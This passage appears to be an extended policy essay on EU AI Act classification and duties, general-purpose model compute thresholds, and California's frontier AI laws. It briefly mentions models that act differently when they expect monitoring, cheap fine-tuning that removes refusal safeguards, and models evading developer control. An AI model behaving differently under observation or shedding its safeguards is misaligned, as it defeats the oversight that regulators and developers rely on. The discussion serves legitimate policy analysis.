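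The objection is convincing for the model as a whole, because no developer can write a useful set of assumptions that covers lending, legal drafting and children's stories at once. It is weaker for a model in one role, such as reading payslips for a lender. The vendor could test a fixed version of the model on 50 common payslip layouts, publish the error rate for each, and have the software send any other layout to a person. The software would need a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar layouts. The vendor would then be acting as the supplier of a payslip reader, with assumptions specific enough for the lender to verify by checking whether its applicants' payslips match the listed layouts.

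The vendor would still depend on the developer for some facts, including whether two models are related. On the HELM benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A vendor that used one to check the other would have had almost no protection against shared mistakes, even though the models came from different suppliers. The developers are much better placed to know whether their models share training data or an earlier model, and they could disclose this without predicting how anyone will use the models.

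## The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI

Under the car industry's method, a supplier writes down what its part is for, and the integrator checks that statement against the vehicle. The EU's AI Act gives a similar statement legal force. For many AI systems, the use that the provider describes determines whether they are "high-risk" and therefore subject to the Act's longest set of duties. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

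### Intended purpose as the trigger

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first covers products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. A safety component is a part that is meant to protect people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. For example, a program that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component, unlike one that picks the lift's music. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), calling a component a "performance optimiser" doesn't stop it from being a safety component if a realistic failure would create a physical hazard. Like the FAA's method, this route bases the class partly on what a failure would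 do.

The other route to high-risk status depends on what the system is used for. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named within each area count, so the list covers software that marks students' exams but not software that books the exam rooms. The amount of computation used to train the model doesn't affect the classification.

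The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these provisions. The Commission published the draft on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but market regulators are likely to use them as a starting point.

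The provider has some control over its own duties because it describes the intended purpose, but the Commission's draft limits that control. If a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything, the Commission will treat listed high-risk uses as part of its purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. To keep the assistant out of the high-risk class, the provider has to exclude those uses clearly and consistently in all its materials. Banning recruitment in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertisements show a manager using the assistant to rank job applicants.

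Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the class either. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer can't change what a system is for, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Duties of providers and deployers

The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. Articles 16 and 26 contain the main lists, and other articles add detail.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
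|---|---|---|
| Risk and data | Manages risks throughout the system's life and checks the quality of training and test data | Makes sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Instructions | Writes technical documentation and instructions that state the system's accuracy | Follows the instructions |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns trained people with the authority to do so |
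| Records | Builds in automatic logging and keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Approval | Assesses conformity, applies the CE mark and registers most Annex III systems | Registers its use if it is a public authority |
| Problems in use | Monitors performance, corrects faults and reports serious incidents to regulators | Monitors the system, suspends use if it sees a serious risk, and tells the provider and regulators |
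| People affected | Gives deployers the information they need to interpret the output | Tells people when a listed system helps decide about them; some deployers must also assess effects on fundamental rights |

A breach of these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In most cases, no independent body checks the provider's work in advance. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need such a check, and providers of other systems do their own assessments.

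The duties apply to companies of any size, but small and medium-sized firms can document a system in a simplified form. The EU has now extended this option to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and meet a financial limit, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Exempt jobs within the listed uses

Some software does only a minor job within a listed use. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt such a system from the high-risk class if it does one of four kinds of work and does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers only Annex III uses, and the Commission wants regulators to read it narrowly. The table draws on examples and explanations in the Commission's draft.

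| Exempt job | Would probably qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the year group applied for | Ranking the applicants |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Producing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones so that a person can review differences | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
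| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

The jobs in both columns are workflow roles, and the same model could perform any of them. In the Commission's example of a visa office, a system can scan applications, convert documents to text, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, and remain exempt. It loses the exemption if it labels documents as more or less useful, hides any of them or suggests what the officer should do next.

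A system can do harm without judging anything, although judgement is a sensible place to draw the line. Suppose the visa software turns scanned bank statements into a table of balances and misreads one statement in 2,000. An office that handles 40,000 applications a year, each with one statement, would receive 20 wrong balances a year. An officer who reads only the table might refuse some of those applicants for lack of funds. Yet the Act lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. A regulator could reply that a wrong balance influences the decision, but the provider classifies the system by its intended task, before anyone has seen an error. The aviation standard for software tools would require the team to consider whether anyone verifies the output.

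The converter would instead be part of a high-risk system if its table went to a second AI system that assesses the applications. The European Commission treats connected systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so that a provider can't escape the duties by splitting its product into harmless-looking parts. The same misread balance could therefore fall under the duties if an AI system reads it but not if an officer does. The difference is reasonable if the officer also looks at the original statement, though the exemption for procedural tasks doesn't expressly require that.

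The exemption for improving finished work has a similar difficulty. The Commission writes that an improvement should not change the rights or legal position of the person affected, but it also accepts systems that flag errors in finished work. For example, an official might refuse a family housing benefit, and the software might then point out that the decision counts three people in the household while the file lists four. Correcting the number might turn the refusal into an award. The Commission's two statements are compatible only if the software does no more than point out the discrepancy and the official decides the case again.

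A system that profiles people can't use any of these exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. The person profiled need not be an applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses software to find departures from its past hiring decisions. That use might qualify for an exemption, but the software also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics, so it profiles them and remains high-risk.

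The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before marketing the system and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states kept it in a simplified form, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Without the register, regulators would have trouble finding the systems whose classification they might question. Regulators can overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the duties. These powers matter because the provider, like Boeing when it classified MCAS, would have to pay for the extra work if it chose the stricter class.

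### How a business becomes the provider

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to another organization in three situations. A recruitment agency that puts its own brand on a high-risk CV-ranking tool becomes the tool's provider, although it and the original provider can agree to divide the duties differently. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version. A university that buys an ordinary writing assistant and sets it up to grade entrance essays also becomes a provider, because the new purpose is on the list of high-risk uses.

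The original company then ceases to be the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires this help to include enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosure of known limitations and "failure modes", and targeted access for testing.

The maker of the writing assistant can stay out of the high-risk class, and avoid having to help the university, by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company whose customer ignores its instructions, and the university could choose a different product. But if the university uses the system for a high-risk purpose anyway, it takes on the full duties of a provider for a system whose weaknesses it may know little about.

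Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier whose models, tools or services become part of it must sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The car industry's safety manuals serve a similar purpose. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may never learn who has built a high-risk system with it, so it is hard to see how the agreement requirement would work in that case.

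It isn't clear whether the university could use Article 25(4) to avoid the effect of the writing assistant's exclusion. The exclusion formally removes only the duty to help a new provider, and the assistant's maker is also a supplier, so Article 25(4) may still apply to it. But a company that has forbidden a use is unlikely to want to sign an agreement to support it. The Commission has been preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which the law firm Paul, Weiss expected in the second or third quarter of 2026.

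### Agents built on someone else's model

The Act has no special class for AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that most of them count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk, so which rules apply to them depends largely on the purpose their provider describes.

Suppose a small company builds a hiring agent on another developer's general-purpose model. The agent removes duplicate applications, looks up the legal requirements for the job, ranks the candidates and invites the best ones to interview. The first two steps might be exempt on their own, but the ranking step makes the whole agent high-risk because the European Commission applies its rule on connected systems to agents too. The small company is the provider even though it didn't train the model.

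An office assistant that can read files and send emails is harder to classify. If its provider has consistently ruled out its use for employment decisions, it is probably not high-risk. But a manager might ask it to rank staff for redundancy. It is unclear whether a single request changes the system's intended purpose and makes the manager's company a provider. If it does, an employee could make the company a provider without anyone else noticing. If it doesn't, the company might use the assistant for a listed high-risk purpose while neither it nor the assistant's maker has a provider's duties.

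The company behind the hiring agent needs the model's developer to tell it where the model is weak, let it test the model with the agent's own tools and instructions, and notify it of updates before they change the agent's behaviour. Article 25(4) gives the company a legal basis for requesting this help. Separate rules, which regulators have been able to enforce since 2 August 2026, also require developers of general-purpose models to give some documentation to companies that build on them.

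*Regulating AI Agents* points out that even a cooperative developer cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting. The agent's builder has to keep looking for those risks while the agent is in use. The same paper argues that other problems are easier for the developer to fix in the model. For example, training a model not to reproduce sensitive training data is more reliable than leaving every builder to add its own filter.

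The agent and its model may also have different supervisors. National authorities supervise the hiring agent, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the model. If the model's developer had also built the hiring agent, the AI Office would supervise both. Two agents that do the same job could therefore have different regulators, depending on who trained the model.

### Objections to the Act's treatment of agents

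*Regulating AI Agents*, by Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt, argues that the Act's performance standards suit conventional software better than agents. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and to perform consistently. A developer can measure an image classifier's accuracy by comparing its answers with known labels, but many tasks given to agents have no known correct answer. The paper cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked popular drinks, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them, and lost money over the month. A business can fail in this way without any single sale being "inaccurate". The paper considers robustness the most relevant of the three standards, though hard to achieve in practice.

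This objection is strongest for open-ended agents like the shopkeeper. An agent in a listed role has a narrower task, parts of which can be tested. The company behind the hiring agent could check whether the agent reads qualifications correctly and whether changing only an applicant's name changes the ranking. Testing whether the agent picks the best candidate would be harder, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed.

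The paper also criticises the Act for relying on human oversight of systems that appeal mainly because people don't have to watch them. Some models appear to behave well when they expect monitoring and differently when they don't, which makes tests before sale less reliable. Its broader argument is that the Act treats an AI system as a product with stable risks and a clear boundary, whereas an agent's risks depend on what it can access and do after deployment.

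*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Chris Reed and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London, focuses on what businesses know about the risks of the agents they use. A business may be unaware of a risk because a supplier kept it confidential, because the supplier didn't know about it either, or because it arises only when several companies' components interact. A disclosure duty like the one in Article 25 can help only when a supplier has the information and is withholding it. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but also assign responsibility to suppliers, according to how much each contributed to a risk, knew about it and could have prevented it. That would match duties to abilities more closely, but a regulator would have to investigate the whole supply chain to work out each company's share, whereas under the AI Act it can start with the provider.

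Even accurate information from a developer may be of limited use. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluators can test a single-purpose system on the task it was trained for, but usually test a general-purpose model's broad abilities with sets of questions. The results often provide little information about how well the model would do a specific job. A developer could truthfully report that its model scores well on reasoning tests, and the hiring company would still not know how often the model misreads a foreign diploma. This supports the Act's decision to regulate the use, but it also means the company using the model has to produce much of the evidence itself.

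### The postponement of July 2026

The duties in this part of the Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. Technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were both late, so the EU passed Regulation 2026/1744 (the AI Omnibus), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Article 25 is in the same part of the Act, so it is delayed too, and a company building a hiring agent today can't yet use it to demand help.

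The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. It moved AI in machinery to machinery safety law, under which the Commission must add comparable requirements.

Systems already on the market get a further advantage. A provider that sells the first copy of a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 must comply from the start. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. When the European Parliament and Council explained this rule, they did not address AI models that run on a developer's servers. If the developer updates the model, the CV tool may rank people differently even though its vendor has changed nothing, and the vendor could argue that the design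 is the same.

For now, the EU can enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models but not those on companies and others who build or use high-risk systems. The Act's bans on certain practices and its rules on telling people about AI are also in force. The Act is organised around uses, and lawmakers added the model rules late in the negotiations.

The Omnibus added a ban that, for providers, depends partly on what a system can do. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not market an AI system in the EU whose purpose is to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Whatever purpose the provider states, the ban also applies if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design or abilities and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make such material.

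### Compensation from product makers

Regulators enforce the AI Act, and it gives injured people no right to damages. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 lets some of them claim compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

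Suppose a manufacturer sells an infusion pump for home use that relies on another company's AI model to read prescriptions, and the model misreads a dose. The patient can sue the pump's manufacturer for selling a defective product. If a defect in the model made the pump defective, the patient can also sue the model's supplier, provided the manufacturer had control over building the model into the pump. Each company is liable for the full amount, so the patient can collect from either one, and the companies can settle their shares between themselves. Courts can order the companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that one is likely.

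The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data, with some exceptions for property and data used for work. It doesn't cover discrimination or financial loss on their own. A patient who receives an overdose can therefore claim compensation from the model's supplier, but someone who loses a job offer or university place because of a faulty ranking would usually have to rely on other law.

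## The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose, but a general-purpose model may not have a single purpose. A separate chapter, Articles 51 to 56, therefore bases developers' duties on what their models can do. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching them since 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

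### Why lawmakers added duties on models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risk of its use. The member states and Parliament later added the chapter on models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In 2022 the member states wanted general-purpose models to meet requirements such as risk management, data governance and accuracy. The final Act instead requires most model developers to share information, and requires risk management only for the most advanced models.

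The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two reasons for regulating models. Companies that build on a model need to understand it to meet their own duties under the AI Act. The most advanced models may also create risks that spread to many products at once.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar division among safety specialists. Traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. Researchers who study the most advanced AI usually look for properties that don't depend on the application, such as an ability to evade human control.

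### Two tiers of duties

The Act has one set of duties for every general-purpose model and a further set for models with "systemic risk".

| | Every general-purpose model | Further duties for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that indicates membership | More than 10²³ operations, if the model generates language, or makes images or video from text | More than 10²⁵ operations |
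| Information for authorities | Keep technical documentation and supply it on request | Notify the Commission of the model and report serious incidents |
| Information for others | Explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it; publish a summary of the training content | None |
| Conduct | Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its hardware from attack |
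| Free and open-source models | Exempt from the documentation duties | No exemption |

The lower figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines and is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

In the lending example, the vendor would receive documentation about the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This would help the vendor build the software, but none of these items covers how often the model misreads a payslip.

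The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the model's reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that figure, often before training has finished.

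The developer can dispute the classification, for instance with test results showing that the model is much less capable than the leading models. It can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of carrying out the duties. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10²⁴ operations. Showing that ESM3 is general-purpose is a difficult part of that case, since the Commission's usual criterion covers models that produce language, images or video.

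### Changing someone else's model

Many companies train an existing model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. The Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission says this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

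For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute with the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, used in training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The training takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes systemic risk. A company that modifies the model would become a provider above 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

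| Modification | Tokens | Operations | Share of original compute | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lending vendor trains the model on financial documents | 1 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.005% | No |
| Someone trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests | 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00005% | No |
| A company adds a very large new collection of text | 8 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes |

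The second modification could do the most harm, although it is more than 600,000 times too small to reach the threshold. The Commission's test measures how much training someone adds, and removing safeguards may take very little training. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning can remove the controls inside a model, though controls on the hosting platform can survive.

The Commission could treat the person who removed the safeguards as a provider, because the one-third test is only indicative and the modification has plainly changed the systemic risk. But that person may be anonymous, and the Commission's summary describes the test as if it were decisive.

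The original developer is easier to find. The guidelines justify the one-third threshold partly because the developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that it should anticipate many smaller ones. A developer that plans to publish its model's parameters can test beforehand how easily further training removes the safeguards. It can't recall copies after publication. If customers can fine-tune the model only through the developer's own service, the developer can refuse suspicious jobs.

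The indicative one-third test also leaves a gap for models trained with compute just below the systemic-risk threshold. If a company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵. The Act presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities, but the company added 31% of the original compute, so it isn't the new model's provider under the test. The original developer's model never crossed the threshold. Unless the Commission looks beyond the test, it is unclear who would hold the additional duties.

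A business can also become a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, and a vendor builds the model into software sold there anyway, the guidelines treat the vendor as the model's provider. The vendor would then have to document training that another company carried out.

### The Code of Practice and other people's uses

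A developer can't supervise every customer, so it needs to know how much the Act expects it to do about uses it doesn't control. The most detailed guidance is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission released in July 2025. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

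artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the main steps. The developer identifies systemic risks and studies them through simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and monitoring after release. Before it continues development or releases the model, it decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin. If they aren't, it must act to reduce them.

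The measures include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering, continuous monitoring, safeguards for the tools that others connect to the model, and phased access. For example, a developer whose model is unusually good at finding flaws in software could first offer it to security firms it has vetted, then open it to more customers while watching for accounts that seem to be preparing attacks. These measures don't require the developer to approve each customer's product.

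Monitoring and phased access require the developer to host the model. If the developer publishes the parameters, other people can run copies that it cannot monitor, so it has to rely much more on tests before release and on safeguards inside the model.

The safety chapter also covers a narrow range of harm. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the Code concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could comply with the whole chapter without checking whether its model can read a payslip. That check remains the lending vendor's job under the high-risk rules, which don't yet apply.

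The Code doesn't fully protect developers who follow it, because only a harmonised standard (a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised) creates a legal presumption that a company complies with the rules. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write any such standards for general-purpose models.

### The argument for regulating only uses

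Some critics think lawmakers should have left models out of the Act. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, objected to the member states' early proposal because a developer can't guarantee that its model will be effective and unbiased in someone else's product. Careful design can improve the model in general, but it can't establish that the model grades essays fairly or that software should be used to grade them at all.

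Engler wanted developers to give a copy of the model and its documentation to any company that uses the model for a high-risk purpose. That company could test the model as much as it liked and would take full responsibility for the result.

The final Act avoids much of this objection because it doesn't ask the developer to vouch for every product. Engler's alternative would also help the lending vendor by letting it keep one fixed version of the model, instead of using one that the developer might update at any time. But some faults, such as a tendency to repeat sensitive training data, would still be easier for the developer to fix, and every copy gives someone else the chance to remove the safeguards. Engler acknowledges that his proposal would probably make misuse slightly worse, and he relies on other measures, such as content moderation, to limit it.

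Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue more broadly that defences against misuse belong mainly where the attack arrives, such as in email scanners that block malicious links. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A phishing email, for example, contains a link to click before some urgent deadline, as do many honest emails. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer therefore couldn't stop a model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

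They accept a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also say their argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals allow for duties on developers. They point out that misuse is easier to recognise from an account's history than from a single request, and they would require anyone who hosts a model, often its developer, to monitor and report misuse. They also refer to the "least cost avoider" principle, which assigns a legal duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. An email company is probably best placed to block a malicious link, but only the developer can protect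 the parameters from theft before release, and usually only the developer can change the model's training if tests reveal a dangerous tendency.

An IEEE Spectrum article from February 2026 states the position without these qualifications in its title, "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use". One reply, about cost, is that rules on use may sound friendlier to business but often apply far more widely. Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional discusses this argument. If 200 lenders buy the same software, a rule on credit decisions covers all 200, while a rule on the underlying model covers one developer. The comparison is incomplete, though, because the developer's compliance wouldn't show that any of the 200 lenders treats its applicants fairly.

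Another reply is that a regulator can't list the uses in time. Jeremie Harris told a committee of Canada's Parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that nobody can count all the applications of a system like ChatGPT and that trying to regulate them one by one would fail. He limited this argument to the more extreme risks, which he thought came "irreducibly" from the model. Harm can also occur before a model has any commercial use, as it did in the laboratory tests that led to the EU's 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

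These replies support duties on developers for dangers that are much the same across uses, or that only the developer can reduce efficiently. They give little reason to judge a lending decision by the size of the model behind it. Maldonado wants laws on the most advanced models but would keep discrimination and privacy under separate rules about how models are used.

### What training compute predicts

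If some models deserve extra duties, lawmakers need a way to identify them. Training compute was an attractive criterion, according to Toner and Fist's report on workshops with researchers and companies, because more compute usually makes a given type of model more capable. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

The relationship rests on "scaling laws", which researchers found by training models of different sizes. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that a model's prediction error falls reliably as compute and data increase, and that lower error tends to mean better performance on practical tasks. Developers can therefore forecast roughly how good a model will be before they train it. However, they can't reliably forecast a particular ability from scaling laws or a compute figure, and models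 have sometimes gained abilities that nobody predicted.

A regulator can apply a compute test earlier than a capability test, because a developer must plan its hardware before training begins. But the European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability. Its guidelines count the computation used to generate private artificial training data, including examples the developer discards. They exclude safety testing and failed experiments whose only benefit was what the staff learned. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement, so an honest estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ could describe a training run that used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

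Regulators also depend on developers for these figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to verify them.

### Smaller models that learn from larger ones

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "parent". The student can acquire much of the parent's ability at a fraction of the cost. Under the guidelines, the developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the parent.

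Suppose the model with 100 billion parameters from the earlier example writes 10 trillion tokens of private training text for a student with 20 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on one, so writing the text adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 3.2 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the systemic-risk threshold, even though the student's abilities depend on a parent model that exceeded the threshold.

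If the student matched the most advanced models, it would still count as having systemic risk under the Act, because the legal test is capability and compute only creates a presumption. But under the guidelines, developers currently have to notify the Commission only when a model crosses one of the compute thresholds. If the student stayed below them, its developer would have the additional duties but would not have to tell the Commission, which would need to discover the model's abilities some other way.

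### Compute spent while a model runs

Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem several times. Suppose a model writes a working program on 20% of its attempts, and an automatic test identifies the programs that work. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A vendor could make this improvement by changing one software setting, without changing the model's parameters or training compute.

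Ansari suggests that if a model can use more computation on each answer, it might need only 10²⁴ operations of training to gain an ability that would take 10²⁶ in a model that answers in a single pass. Its training would then be a tenth of the 10²⁵ threshold. The actual reduction depends on the task, because extra attempts help most when someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Caputo warned in January 2025 that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might stay under the threshold. The Commission's guidelines, published six months later, partly address this by counting all the training that contributes to a model's abilities, which should include teaching it to reason. They don't count the computation a model uses to reason for customers, which would be hard to attribute to the developer because the customer often decides how long the model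 works on a task.

### Whether to raise the threshold

The threshold also becomes less selective as training runs grow. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a model that barely exceeded 10²⁵ operations when it was the largest in the world would by then have used a tenth of the compute of the leading models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

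The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a revision, and in September Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

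Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would spare some developers from having to notify the Commission about models that are no longer close to the frontier. It would not address distillation or longer reasoning, and would make it easier to use either to avoid the rules. A developer whose unremarkable model crosses a low threshold knows this and can present evidence to the Commission, but if a dangerous model stays below a high threshold, the Commission has to notice it and designate it.

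Maldonado would replace fixed figures with a regularly updated definition based on the capabilities that make the gravest harms possible. This would match the purpose of the rules more closely, but developers couldn't be sure whether they were covered until they had test results. Ansari would keep compute as a first screen and use other controls once a model is in service. The Commission already has the legal power to add capability tests to the compute figure, but it would need reliable tests and enough staff to apply them to models that developers haven't reported.

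## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois also use training compute, along with revenue, to determine developers' duties. Their compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and most of the duties require disclosure. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, a little over a year after the governor vetoed a much stricter bill.

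### The vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. As Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise it, developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the more controversial provisions included annual independent audits and a requirement that, before training a model, developers have a way to shut it down completely. Penalties could have reached 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so the caps would have been at least $10 million and $30 million for any covered model.

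Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A large model would have faced stringent standards even for trivial tasks. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, in which case the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

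A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and still applies regardless of where a model is used. Wiener had removed the shutdown requirement, the audits and the largest penalties. A crude trigger is easier to accept when the law places a lighter burden on developers it covers by mistake, but SB 53 addressed neither of Newsom's objections to the trigger.

### What SB 53 requires

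SB 53 is officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and it has further duties. Because affiliates count, a large group can't avoid these duties by putting its model in a subsidiary with no sales.

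Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
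- a model evading the control of its developer or user

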